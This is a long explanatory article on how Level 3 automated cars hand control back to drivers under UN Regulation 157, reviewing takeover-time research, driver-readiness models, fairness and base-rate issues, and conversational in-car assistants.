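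An unavailable driver is only one reason for a request to take over. For events known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car must ask early enough that it could still stop before the exit if nobody responded. It must wait at least ten seconds before it begins stopping, and should then normally brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared. From a steady 130 km/h, waiting ten seconds and then braking at that limit takes about 19 seconds and 520 metres. For events the car cannot know about in advance, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings, it must ask as soon as it detects them. If a failure means that the system no longer meets the regulation, it must ask immediately.

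A request goes through these stages:

1. The car shows a visual signal and adds a sound, a vibration or both. It also shuts off films, games and anything else unrelated to driving on its built-in screens. The regulation has no equivalent for a phone in the driver's hand.
2. After four seconds at most, the signals become stronger and must include one that the driver can feel, unless the car is stationary. The car may slow down but generally may not stop yet.
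3. If the driver has still not taken over, the car starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, which normally means stopping with its hazard lights on. It may do this no earlier than ten seconds after the request began, unless there is a severe failure, in which case it may start at once.

The ten seconds are the minimum time the car must wait, and the driver can still take over after that, while the car is slowing down. If the car stops, the system switches off and the car may not move again without manual input. The driver can reactivate the system only after restarting the engine, so someone who sleeps through a request to take over cannot just wake up and let the car carry on.

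Stopping is also risky. The regulation requires the car to stop where the risk is lowest in the circumstances, which could be on a hard shoulder. But a system that works only up to 60 km/h does not have to be able to change lanes, so it may stop in a live motorway lane. Systems approved for higher speeds must be able to change lanes while stopping. In the earlier calculation, this means that withholding control does little harm only if the car can reach a safe place to stop.

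### How a driver can take control

According to the regulation's introduction, there is "always the possibility for the driver to override the system, at any time". The detailed rules are less absolute and vary by control.

| What the driver does | Normal effect | Role of attention |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the off switch | The system switches off, provided the driver has control of the steering | No separate attention test |
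| Steers | Overrides the automated steering above a set force and duration, and switches the system off if the driver is holding the wheel | The threshold must vary with attentiveness |
| Brakes harder than the car is braking | Overrides the speed control, and switches the system off if the driver is holding the wheel | None |
| Accelerates | May override the speed control within limits, and switches the system off if it does so while the driver is holding the wheel | None |
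| Takes hold of the wheel after a request, without steering | Switches the system off | The car must confirm that the driver is attentive |

Under the rules, a driver counts as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead or at the mirrors, or if their head movements are mainly directed towards the driving task. A driver absorbed in a film could therefore count as available, because they are blinking and moving, but not as attentive.

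The car may require more steering from an inattentive driver before it gives up control. Under the regulation, the force and duration needed to override the system "shall vary depending on parameters that include criteria used for driver attentiveness". The regulation does not specify how they should vary, but the stated purpose is to prevent unintentional overrides, so the natural reading is that someone looking at their lap must turn the wheel harder or for longer than someone watching the road. It sets no numbers and only requires the threshold to be "reasonable". Steering above the threshold "shall override" the system even if the driver is inattentive.

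The rules give the car more room to refuse a driver's input when that input would itself cause a crash. The effect of any control, whether steering, brake or accelerator, "may be reduced or suppressed by the system" if the system has detected an imminent collision risk "due to this driver input". If a driver wakes up and swerves towards a lorry in the next lane, the car may cancel the swerve, even if the driver is now fully alert. The driver's input has to be the cause of the risk, so the clause does not allow the car to overrule a driver just because a collision is near.

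That limit is reliable only when the car perceives the road accurately. Suppose the driver swerves to avoid debris that the car has missed, and the car wrongly detects a vehicle in the next lane. The regulation allows the car to suppress the swerve, and the driver then has no way to correct the mistake in time. This danger is confined to a few seconds and one kind of situation.

A further clause allows the car to delay switching off the system during an emergency manoeuvre, such as hard braking, until the risk of collision has passed. But another paragraph lists the driver switching the system off as one way to end such a manoeuvre. These provisions are hard to reconcile, and manufacturers could reasonably follow them and build cars that behave differently. Manufacturers may also use special rules for overriding the system and switching it off after severe failures, as long as they declare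 those rules and the testing body assesses whether they allow a safe handover.

### A gate with fixed criteria

Under these rules, when a driver takes hold of the wheel after a takeover request, the car must confirm that they are attentive before it hands back control. A driver who brakes, steers firmly or uses the off switch can usually take over without that check. The check is strictest for holding the wheel because that is the most ambiguous action, which someone half asleep could do, and weakest for braking because the brake is usually the least dangerous control to use by mistake.

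Many of the criteria are fixed and public, so drivers can learn them. After a crash, an investigator can check whether the car had detected two signs of driver availability in the previous 30 seconds and whether the driver was looking at the road. A neural network trained separately on each person, like Wilson and Russell's, accounts for differences between people but provides no simple rule to check. Models that predict a driver's readiness from many signals at once have the same problem.

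The regulation does not define how long the eyes must stay shut before the driver counts as unavailable, or how much force on the steering wheel overrides the system. The manufacturer decides, and the testing body examines the evidence, which other people may never see. A camera system that recognises eye closure may use a trained model. The fixed rule then depends on the model's output, and an error in the model can still lead to a wrong judgement about whether the driver is available.

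The bigger weakness is that the criteria measure little of what readiness involves. A driver can meet them without having noticed the closed lane ahead, and the Air France copilots would probably have passed an equivalent test. Taking the wheel adds some evidence of readiness, because a driver who responds to a request has at least understood that they need to do something.

### How long drivers need

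The paragraph that sets the ten seconds gives no reason for the number. Research on takeovers suggests that ten seconds is ample for most drivers but too short for some.

*Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies, provides the broadest evidence. Takeover time averaged about 2.7 seconds across the experimental conditions, but the averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment. They responded more slowly when they were holding a device or doing something that required them to look away from the road. Times also varied more between drivers in conditions with longer averages, so the average is least useful where drivers are slow.

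Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, studied takeovers without an emergency. They asked 26 people in a simulator to resume control at motorway speed, sometimes while reading a magazine. The median time was about 4.5 seconds with no other task and about 6 seconds with the magazine, and individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. These drivers were under no time pressure, so the slowest may have been taking their time rather than struggling. But takeover requests before a motorway exit aren't urgent either, and a driver who took 25 seconds to respond would find the car already stopping.

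In *"Take Over!"*, Gold and colleagues (2013) gave drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with five seconds decided sooner but generally drove worse. A time limit based on when drivers first touch the controls would therefore underestimate how long they need to take over well.

*Transition to Manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) reports the experiment most relevant to a readiness check. In one condition the automation switched off at regular intervals, and in the other it switched off when drivers had been looking away from the road for too long. Drivers' eye movements and steering were steadier in the regular-interval condition, but in both conditions drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their position in the lane.

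This is a problem for any rule that hands control back because the driver is distracted. It is less serious under Regulation 157, because the car keeps driving until the driver responds, whereas the automation in the experiment switched off. But the regulation requires an attention check only at the moment of handover and does not require the car to confirm that the driver has settled in. It allows steering assistance to continue afterwards and fade gradually, which could help during those first 40 seconds, and it requires emergency braking and stability control to stay on.

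All four papers report averages or ranges from experiments, mostly in simulators, where participants know something is going to happen. People who have used a system for months without incident may well be slower to take over. Ten seconds is defensible mainly because the car can stop safely if the driver needs longer.

### Carmakers retreat from Level 3

By late 2026 the European carmakers that had pioneered Level 3 were dropping it from new models. *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (Padeanu, 2026) reports that BMW is not offering its Level 3 system on the updated 7 Series, citing weak demand, but is continuing development. Mercedes-Benz has removed Level 3 from new cars in the United States and paused its development, according to the Ukrainian report *Mercedes-Benz раптово відмовився від просунутого автопілота у нових авто в США* (Auto24). *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*,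 from the German trade magazine Autohaus, also describes both companies as leaving Level 3 for now.

Stellantis, which owns Fiat, Peugeot and Jeep, announced in February 2025 that its Level 3 system was ready, then shelved it before any customer could buy it, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026). The article attributes the retreat to Level 3's high cost, low use and the few roads it works on. Level 3 also shifts part of the responsibility for driving to the manufacturer, which then has to pay for more testing and accept more legal risk.

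These companies are now putting their effort into Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed but require constant supervision. King (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training*, calls Mercedes's version impressive for a "Level 2++" system, partly because drivers can nudge the car through awkward situations without switching the assistance off. The driver's legal position is quite different with these systems, however, because the driver remains responsible throughout. Under UN Regulation No. 171, the equivalent rules for driver assistance, such systems "assist the driver but never replace the driver" (version on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database).

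The retreat to Level 2 therefore moves drivers away from the kind of handback that has the strongest protections. Regulation 157's ten-second minimum does not cover Level 2 cars, whose drivers are supposed to be ready at every moment. Bainbridge explained in 1983 why people are bad at this kind of constant monitoring. Level 2 drivers who steer now and then may stay more engaged than the plant operators she described, but a very capable system will give them less and less to do.

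Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the Chinese government is drafting mandatory national standards for Level 3 and Level 4 cars, which would strengthen requirements to train and inform users to prevent misuse.

### Newer UN rules

In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. The regulations, which also cover Level 3, come in two versions because countries belong to different treaties. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an overview by lawyers at Covington, one version will bind the EU, Japan, South Korea and others once they apply it. The other is a template that countries such as the United States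 and China can choose to adopt.

The binding version will not enter into force before the end of January 2027. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) lists a proposal under which Regulation 157 would no longer apply to lane keeping systems approved under the new rules, so manufacturers might eventually be able to choose between the two.

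The new rules appear to keep the readiness check. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by a company that sells automotive security software, explains that a system with a human fallback must verify that the person is ready before transferring control. If nobody is available or responds, the vehicle must bring itself to a safer state. An amendment summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) also refers to whether someone is looking at the area relevant to driving, which resembles the attention test in Regulation 157.

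The method of approval changes more. Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts rely less on strict tests with pass marks and more on safety management, monitoring of cars in use and a "safety case", according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*. A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough, which here means at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. This approach could allow better readiness estimates than checking for two signs in 30 seconds. It could also move the real criteria from a public regulation into a manufacturer's files, where drivers and independent researchers would find them harder to examine.

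Inside Global Tech also cites disabling the manual controls while the system is active as an example of a safeguard against misuse. This is sensible in a robotaxi, where passengers are not expected to take over, but in a Level 3 car it would remove the driver's override and go well beyond the narrow exceptions in Regulation 157. The overview covers both kinds of vehicle and does not specify which one the example applies to.

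### Distraction warnings in every new EU car

Since 7 July 2026, every newly registered car in the EU has had to include a simpler form of driver monitoring, a system that warns distracted drivers, according to *Nowy obowiązkowy system w autach* (Interia Motoryzacja, 2026). At 50 km/h and above, the warning comes after 3.5 seconds of distraction, during which a car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 49 metres. *EU mandates driver distraction alerts in new cars* (Shu, 2026) notes that the rule makes cameras and sensors inside the car a critical requirement. In Germany, *In Neuwagen sind nun Kameras Pflicht* (n-tv, 2026) found that even data protection advocates were satisfied, but that the beeping annoyed people who tested the cars.

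This kind of system warns the driver but cannot take control or withhold it, unlike the impaired-driving technology that would keep a drunk person from setting off. The person at the wheel is already driving when the warning sounds and keeps driving whether or not they look up. If the system mistakes an attentive driver for a distracted one, the immediate result is an unnecessary beep, although frequent false alarms may teach people to ignore the warning. In a Level 3 car, the same camera could also supply the signs of driver availability used under Regulation 157. An error in that role, if it lasted long enough, could end with the car stopping on a motorway.

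## Models that predict whether a driver is ready

The checks in Regulation 157 establish that a driver is present, awake and, in some cases, looking at the road. Researchers have been working on more ambitious models that use video or body signals to predict whether the driver could take over well. These models learn from examples, so their predictions depend on what somebody recorded as the right answer for each one.

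### From camera to verdict

Cameras film the driver, or sensors record signals such as heart rate and skin conductance, which rises when people sweat. Software usually reduces each frame of video to a few numbers, such as the angle of the head, the position of each hand and the probability that the driver is looking at the road. A neural network then takes in the numbers from a short sequence of frames, because a single frame may not distinguish a driver who is looking up from a phone from one who is looking down at it. It outputs a readiness score, a predicted takeover time, or just "ready" or "not ready".

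To train the network, researchers label each example with the output they want, and software adjusts the network to bring its actual output closer to that label. Nobody can observe readiness directly, so the label has to be something people can record instead. Kazemi, Rezaei and Azarmi (2024) point out in *Evaluating Driver Readiness in Conditionally Automated Vehicles* that the field has no generally accepted measure of readiness.

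### The label decides what "ready" means

One way to measure a driver's readiness is to have observers rate it. Kazemi and colleagues had two licensed drivers watch video of drivers' faces and rate each two-second clip from 1 (not attentive) to 5 (fully ready). They averaged the two ratings and filled in the gaps to get a score for every frame. Their model's predictions were off by 0.363 points on average.

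The rating instructions defined all five levels by head pose and eye direction, which were also the model's inputs. Its apparent accuracy therefore shows how well it learned to imitate two people's readings of a face. The people in the videos were following instructions to look at particular parts of the cabin and were not about to take over a car.

Takeover time is more objective because a computer can record when the driver touches the controls. But a fast takeover can be a bad one, as it was for drivers given less warning in Gold and colleagues' experiment.

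How well the driver drives after a handover is the measure closest to what a gate needs to predict. But it also depends on the road and the traffic, and researchers can measure it only if the driver gets control. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025), which covers 57 drivers, treats reaction time, subjective quality and objective quality separately, which seems wise.

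Suppose a driver looks up at once, needs six seconds to take the wheel and then steers smoothly. Observers would probably rate this driver as ready, and a measure of driving quality would give the same result, but a model trained to predict takeover time would class the driver as slow. A system that relied on that model might not hand back control to someone who would have driven well.

In *Safe Control Transitions*, Greer, Deo and colleagues checked how well the different labels agree. They used recordings of more than 100 people in a Tesla on a test track in Iowa. The car drove itself at 30 mph while people texted, read, counted coins or sat with their eyes closed. The automation switched off at the moment it signalled them to take over. The researchers measured the largest change in speed and the largest distance from the centre of the lane over the next five seconds.

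On average, as expected, attentive drivers changed speed the least and those who had closed their eyes drifted furthest. But the readiness index, which is based on observers' ratings, correlated only very slightly with either measure. Takeover time correlated slightly with the change in speed and not at all with drift. Greer and colleagues call the link inconclusive. They suspect that part of the problem was drivers who braked to a halt, which registers as a huge change in speed even when stopping is sensible.

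Kazemi and colleagues do cite a simulator experiment by Kim and colleagues in which drivers with higher readiness took over sooner and controlled the car better. But a model could reproduce observers' ratings perfectly and still be of little use for predicting how a handback will go. Anyone who wants to use such a model to decide whether to hand back control should first check it against actual driving.

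### Driver-Net's three cameras

In *Driver-Net*, Rezaei and Azarmi (2025) argue that models that track only the driver's face miss what the hands and body are doing. They put three cameras in a real Jaguar inside the University of Leeds driving simulator, one facing the driver, one at the side and one over the driver's shoulder. Thirty people drove manually or let the car drive, and sometimes used a tablet, texted or took a phone call. The dataset has 540 clips from each camera, each 10 to 25 seconds long. Two experts labelled the last frame of each clip "ready" or "not ready" for a takeover request made about two seconds earlier.

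One part of the network takes the last 1.6 seconds of video from all three cameras and learns which patterns matter. Another part takes measurements that existing software extracts from the same video: head angles from the front camera, joint positions from the side camera and hand positions from the camera behind. Rezaei and Azarmi tried three ways of combining the two parts' outputs: joining them end to end, adding them together, and cross-attention, in which the network learns how much weight to give each measurement based on the video. Joining them end to end worked best.

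| What the network uses | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Head angles only | 43.2% |
| Hand positions only | 69.3% |
| Body pose only | 71.1% |
| All three measurements | 86.9% |
| Video only | 88.0% |
| Video and measurements, joined end to end | 95.1% |

The paper's abstract gives an accuracy of up to 95.8%, but in the detailed results that figure appears as precision, a different measure. The accuracies there are 95.1% for the test above and 95.4% for a cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set.

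The 95.1% score is also hard to interpret. Of the 1,620 videos, 654 are labelled "ready". About half of the 1,222 training videos, roughly 613, had that label, which would leave only about 41 "ready" videos among the 398 in the test set. If so, a model that always output "not ready" would score about 90% on that test. The cross-validation result is more convincing because it used the whole dataset, on which that model would score only about 60%.

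Head angles did worse than guessing, which is surprising because many driver monitors rely on them. Greer and colleagues found nearly the opposite, as their model predicted observers' ratings better from gaze alone than from gaze and hands together. They thought their hand classifiers might be too inaccurate, and their cameras often had a blocked or partial view of the hands. Driver-Net had a camera behind the driver to capture the hands. Camera placement may therefore matter as much as which part of the body a model uses.

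Driver-Net seems to judge mainly how the driver reacts to being asked, since the label describes the driver about two seconds after a request and the network uses the last 1.6 seconds. That would suit a check at the moment of handover, like the attention test in Regulation 157, but it is less useful for deciding beforehand whether to ask. Because the labels are two experts' opinions, the 95% figure measures agreement with them, not the share of handbacks that would go well.

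### When driving and body signals disagree

For *When Context Dominates*, Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) recorded body signals as well as driving, because cameras miss whatever doesn't show on the outside. Their 38 participants, aged 28 on average, each went through six takeovers in a simulator. The hazard was either a pedestrian who walked into the road and stopped there, or a crashed or stopped car blocking the left lane. While the car drove itself, participants had no other task, held a conversation, or did a memory task that required tracking the last two items they had heard.

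The researchers measured steering, speed and braking, and asked people to rate their workload after each takeover. A wristband recorded heart rhythm and skin conductance. A sensor pad on the forehead used near-infrared light to track blood oxygen at the front of the brain, which usually rises when that area works harder.

The type of hazard made the most difference to how people drove. Drivers with no other task took about 15 seconds from first touching the controls to clearing the pedestrian, and about 8.6 seconds to clear the blocked lane. Conversation and the memory task changed these times by less than a second on average, and the changes were not statistically significant. A longer takeover isn't necessarily worse, since stopping for a pedestrian can take longer than changing lanes. The pedestrian also consistently came earlier in the experiment, so practice may explain part of the difference.

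The body signals changed with the task, but in an unexpected direction. In the pedestrian scenario, drivers had about five bursts of skin conductance when they had no other task and about two when they were doing the memory task. They also rated the memory condition as less mentally demanding. Brain oxygen was lower in some of the task conditions, and heart rhythm did not differ reliably in the main analysis.

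Azimi and colleagues conclude that a driver may perform adequately while under a high mental load, so a system that monitors only behaviour can miss strain. Their data support a weaker claim, that driving performance and internal signals do not always change together. If the signals do show strain, it was greatest in people who had nothing to do but watch. The researchers suggest that waiting for a rare emergency is itself demanding, or that drivers neglected the extra task to watch the road. They don't report whether the individuals with unusual signals took over any worse, and building a readiness model would require that information.

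Han, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Predicting Drivers’ Takeover Readiness and Supporting Takeover Transitions*, got more encouraging results from body signals. Their 32 participants played Tetris while a simulated car drove itself. Skin conductance was the most important predictor of how well people took over, followed by heart rate, and the best model used data from the 11 seconds before the takeover. The two findings are compatible because everyone in this experiment played the same game, and a signal can help to rank people doing the same thing but be misleading once they start doing something else.

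A bigger difficulty for readiness models is that readiness depends on the hazard. The same driver may be ready to steer round a parked car but not to deal with a pedestrian, and a model that monitors only the driver cannot detect which is coming. Kazemi and colleagues describe an earlier system, by Braunagel and colleagues, that did take the road into account. It combined the complexity of the traffic, the driver's other task and gaze direction, and predicted readiness with 79% accuracy among 81 people in a simulator. That is well below Driver-Net's figure, but the labels and data are different, so the comparison is weak evidence about which approach is better.

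### A range instead of a single number

*A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation* (Jeevanandam and Jain, 2026) proposes a method that gives a range of possible states rather than a single score, which doesn't show how uncertain the estimate is. The method estimates a driver's trust in the automation, perceived risk of an accident and workload, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

The method fits a separate model to each person. For trust, the model has this form:

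next trust = a × current trust + b × (1 in a construction zone, 0 elsewhere) + c ± e

The numbers a, b and c describe how that person's trust changes from one second to the next. The last number, e, is the largest error the model allows for. The method assumes only that errors stay within this limit, while many other methods assume that errors follow a bell curve, which takes a lot of data to check.

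Suppose trust is currently between 0.60 and 0.70, the road is clear, a is 0.9, c is 0.06 and e is 0.02. A second later, trust must be between 0.58 and 0.71. The range has grown because the errors add up. Now suppose this driver is using the automation, and does so only when trust is above 0.65. The software can discard everything below 0.65, which leaves 0.65 to 0.71. The real method draws these boundaries more loosely to avoid ruling out the true state. The driver also occasionally reports their own trust, risk and workload, which narrows the range further. If no possible state fits all the evidence, the model must be wrong, and the software refits it at the next report.

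Jeevanandam and Jain tested the method on 20 people aged 19 to 33 in a simulator. They had to leave out five people, three because they never switched between manual and automated driving during the part of the drive used to fit the models, and two because they crashed. For 11 of the remaining 15, the range agreed with at least three-quarters of their later self-reports.

One person's ranges covered 0.4% of the possible states on average, and another's covered 38%. Both were consistent with every self-report, but a wide range is much more likely to be right. The method also predicted whether people would be using the automation a minute later, scoring 0.82 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A standard method that assumes bell-curve errors scored 0.76. For predictions 15 seconds ahead, the two methods scored 0.74 and 0.72 respectively.

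Nobody has yet used these ranges in a gate, and they describe whether a driver wants to rely on the automation, not whether the driver is ready. But suppose a similar method put the probability of readiness between 0.80 and 0.95. With the costs assumed earlier, a fairly competent system should hand back control only if the probability is above about 0.91. The range includes that threshold, so the car should alert the driver and collect more evidence if it has time. A struggling system, with a threshold of about 0.51, should hand back control at once because the whole range is above it. A single estimate of 0.88 would lead the competent system to keep control without showing that the decision was close.

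People whom the model fits badly have wide predicted ranges, so a cautious gate would delay handing control back to them more often, even if they were just as ready as everyone else. The method also depends on asking people how they feel, and the question itself may change their state.

### When most drivers are ready

About 60% of the examples in Driver-Net's dataset show drivers who are not ready. The share might be far smaller on real roads, in which case a "not ready" verdict would be wrong more often, even if the model were just as accurate at recognizing both ready and unready drivers.

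Suppose 5% of drivers are unready when a handback is due, and a model is right 95% of the time for both ready and unready drivers. Out of 2,000 handbacks:

| | Model's verdict: ready | Model's verdict: unready | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver is ready | 1,805 | 95 | 1,900 |
| Driver is unready | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| Total | 1,810 | 190 | 2,000 |

Half of the model's "unready" verdicts are wrong, compared with only 5 of its 1,810 "ready" verdicts, or about 0.3%. If 60% of drivers were unready, as in the laboratory data, about 97% of the same model's "unready" verdicts would be correct.

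A false ready verdict hands the car to someone who may be asleep or unaware of what is ahead, while a false unready verdict leaves a system driving after it has requested a takeover, or makes it stop, possibly in a motorway lane. For a fairly competent system, the extra harm calculated earlier was 90 for each false ready verdict and 9 for each false unready one. The 5 false ready verdicts here therefore add up to 450, and the 95 false unready verdicts add up to 855, so the milder error does more harm overall because it is much more common.

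The gate is still well worth having in that case. Handing back to everybody would put 100 unready drivers in control and add a penalty of 9,000, compared with 1,305 for the gate's mistakes. For a struggling system, however, the gate's mistakes add 4,905 and handing back to everybody adds 5,000, so the gate makes almost no difference. These calculations also leave out the risk that drivers learn to ignore verdicts that are wrong half the time.

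An "unready" verdict is therefore a good reason to sound an alert and check again, but a poor reason to refuse control outright. If a second check had the same accuracy and made its mistakes independently, about 95% of drivers who failed both would be unready, but about five more unready drivers would get through. The mistakes probably wouldn't be independent, though. A camera that misreads someone because of their glasses or the shape of their eyes will probably misread them again two seconds later.

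### New drivers and different faces

The example assumed that the model is equally accurate for everyone. Testing that requires at least trying the model on people who were not in the training data. Greer and colleagues did this for the parts of their system that read gaze and hands. They trained these parts on nine people, each time leaving one person out and testing on that person. From the best camera position, the system correctly located the left hand 79% of the time and the right hand 90% of the time. It recognised what the hands were holding about three-quarters of the time.

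Rezaei and Azarmi don't report keeping drivers separate in this way. Their data has 540 moments from 30 drivers, about 18 each on average, so a random split would put nearly everyone in both the training and the test data. The network could then do well partly by learning how particular people sit. Its accuracy for a driver it wasn't trained on may be lower than 95%, and the published results don't show by how much.

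Fitting a model to each driver is one way round this, and Han and colleagues think it has great potential. But a personal model needs data from that person, which a rental car won't have on the first day. Some drivers also don't provide the behaviour needed to fit one, such as the three people who never switched modes.

The best recent evidence on how accuracy differs between demographic groups comes from general gaze-tracking software, not from cars. In *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation*, Akgül, Şahin and Kalkan (2026) tested five models that estimate where a person is looking from ordinary images. On images from the dataset used for training, average error ranged from 9.8 to 10.7 degrees for faces labelled Caucasian and from 10.7 to 12.3 degrees for faces labelled Afro-American. The error for Asian faces fell in between for every model. Differences between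 men and women were generally smaller. Only about 7% of the training images showed Afro-American faces, but giving under-represented groups more weight in training did not consistently close the gap.

Moving to a different dataset increased errors more, to between 16 and 21 degrees for four of the models and around 40 for the fifth. The gap in error between Caucasian and Afro-American faces also widened for three models, in one case to more than 4 degrees, but it shrank for a fourth and reversed for the fifth. A few degrees could matter in a car, because a driver's gaze angle changes only slightly between the road and the speedometer. Greer and colleagues found that their software often confused the two.

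These results do not transfer directly to cars, where cameras are often infrared and fixed in place. The statistical tests also treated every image as independent, although many show the same person, so they overstate how certain the differences are. The ethnic labels are also a crude stand-in for skin tone. *TrustSkin* (2025) notes that such labels are socially constructed and inconsistently applied. It also finds that skin-tone bias has been studied comparatively little in software that reads emotions from faces, whose uses include driver monitoring.

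There is even less evidence on age, disability and eyewear. The participants in the body-signal experiments were mostly in their twenties. In *From Awareness to Intent* (2026), Wang, He and colleagues tested displays that show drivers what an automated car has detected. Their 48 participants were aged 23 to 42 and had normal or corrected vision and no neurological or motor impairments. Samples like these cannot show how a model would judge a 75-year-old or someone who steers with one hand. Rezaei and Azarmi recruited drivers of various ages but give no results by age, skin tone or eyewear. Kazemi and colleagues mention an early method for tracking head and gaze that kept working when drivers wore glasses. This is some reassurance, but it isn't evidence about dark sunglasses or newer models.

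If observers tend to rate alert drivers with a drooping eyelid as drowsy, a model that uses those ratings as training labels will repeat the mistake, and the mistake will be scored as correct when the model is tested against the same ratings. Comparing the model's predictions with how people drive could expose the error.

Developers also need to report error rates for each driver. A false unready rate of 5% could mean that the model wrongly flags every ready driver one time in twenty, which is a nuisance. It could also mean that the model wrongly flags one driver in twenty every time, and that driver could never pass the readiness check to get control back.

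## Cars that talk to drivers and change what they measure

A readiness model learns from drivers who received a particular set of signals, usually a beep or a single takeover request. Researchers are now testing cars that use a language model to talk with the driver. Such a car can ask a question, react to the answer and perhaps remember it on the next trip. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, points out that the car helps to produce the behaviour it uses to judge the driver.

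### A glance and an answer

In Feng's example, a driver is watching a film as the car nears unfamiliar roadworks. The car asks them to stop the film and check the road. They look up briefly and say "I'm ready". The car then has to choose whether to prepare the driver further, request a takeover or keep driving.

The glance could mean that the driver has seen the blocked lane and understood what to do about it, or the driver may simply have looked because the car asked. The reply could mean that the driver is able to take over, but Feng notes that it might only express confidence in the car or willingness to cooperate. A driver who wants to get back to the film also has a reason to give that reply.

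Drivers who sincerely say they are ready to take control can still be wrong, because they can feel ready well before their steering becomes steady. Looking at the road, understanding the scene, intending to act and being able to control the car all develop at different speeds.

### Revealed and induced readiness

Some behaviour reveals a state the driver was already in, such as when someone looks up at roadworks because they have noticed them. The car's own prompt can also induce that glance, and the camera records it the same way in both cases.

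Suppose 70 out of 100 drivers have understood that a lane ahead is closed. The numbers below are invented and based on the assumption that drivers learn nothing from the glance itself.

| | Drivers who understand (70) | Drivers who don't (30) | Share of those looking who understand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up without a prompt | 63 | 3 | 95% |
| Look up when the car asks | 69 | 27 | 72% |

A gaze detector that catches every glance is perfectly accurate in both rows, but a glance is much weaker evidence of understanding in the second row. Only an unprompted glance would clear the 91% threshold for a fairly competent system. If engineers set up the system using unprompted glances and later added a voice that tells people to look up, the system could hand control to 27 drivers who don't understand the situation instead of 3.

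The main reason to ask drivers to look at the road is that they learn something from looking. A prompt can therefore make drivers readier while making their glances less informative as evidence of readiness. Feng allows that existing models may still be usable in a talking car, some with only new thresholds and others with retraining or a record of earlier prompts as an extra input. But separating behaviour that reveals a driver's readiness from behaviour that a prompt induced is still an unsolved problem.

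### What a question costs

"Which lane is open?" is a better question than "Are you ready?", because a driver who hasn't looked can only guess the answer. But answering it takes attention and time that the driver may need for the manoeuvre. At 130 km/h, the car travels 180 metres during a five-second exchange, which also uses half of the ten seconds that Regulation 157 guarantees before the car may normally begin to stop.

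Under Feng's rule, the car should ask a question only if the expected improvement in the driving decision outweighs the attention and time the question takes. Take the earlier losses of 1 for handing control to a ready driver, 100 for handing it to an unready one and 10 for keeping it. If the driver has an 80% chance of being ready, the best choice without asking is to keep control, with a loss of 10. If the answer perfectly identified ready drivers, the car could hand control only to them, and the expected loss would fall to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8. The question would then be worth asking if the attention and time it took counted as a loss of less than 7.2. If all drivers say "I'm ready" whether they are or not, the answer can't improve the decision, and asking still takes time.

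The car also has to drive safely while it waits for an answer. Feng argues that designers should plan the conversation and the driving together, including how long the car should wait and what it should do if the answer is unclear or never comes. A message such as "you can continue reading" gives the driver permission to stop paying attention, and a language model that rephrases such a message can change how much permission it implies.

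### Talking to sleepy drivers

The main practical reason for a car to talk to its driver is that drivers with nothing to do get drowsy. In early experiments, such as the one in *Driven to Discussion* by Large, Burnett and colleagues, a hidden researcher simulated the digital assistant.

Mahajan, Large and colleagues used a similar set-up in *Exploring the benefits of conversing with a digital voice assistant*. Their 24 participants each did two half-hour simulator drives, one with an assistant and one without. The assistant started a new exchange about the traffic, the route or music at least every three minutes, but never in the last minute before the takeover request. Six drivers nodded off briefly without the assistant, and none did with it. With the assistant, drivers took about 39% less time to get their hands on the wheel, feet on the pedals and eyes on the road, after adjustment for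 factors such as age and where they looked.

This is the most encouraging result for takeovers, but the study measured outward signs of readiness. Mahajan and colleagues did not analyse how people drove afterwards, because they assumed that anyone who stopped at the red light that followed was alert again. The assistant had also told drivers about a pedestrian crossing and a new speed limit ahead, so the information may have helped more than the conversation. Drivers with the assistant glanced more often at the road and the traffic signal, which the researchers took as a sign of better situation awareness. They also thought drivers were partly checking what the assistant had just told them, in which case the assistant prompted some of those glances.

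*Small Talk, Big Impact?* (Cockram, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested a language model in a real automated car. Forty people rode round a closed track in Australia until the repetitive laps made them drowsy. An assistant called Zoe, which ran on GPT-4, then started a two-minute conversation with 25 of them. These 25 rated themselves less sleepy than before, and afterwards they were significantly less sleepy than the 15 people who had heard nothing.

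On video, the drivers who talked to Zoe also looked around more. But Zoe had asked them questions like "What do you see around us?", so they would have looked around whether or not they were ready to drive. Some kept yawning and blinking slowly. One touched the steering wheel when the voice began, then relaxed when they realised it wasn't a takeover request. The sleepiness ratings could also partly reflect expectations, since people knew whether they had just had a conversation and gave their ratings aloud to a safety driver in the next seat. Drivers got a takeover request on the last lap, but Cockram and colleagues left the takeover out of their analysis.

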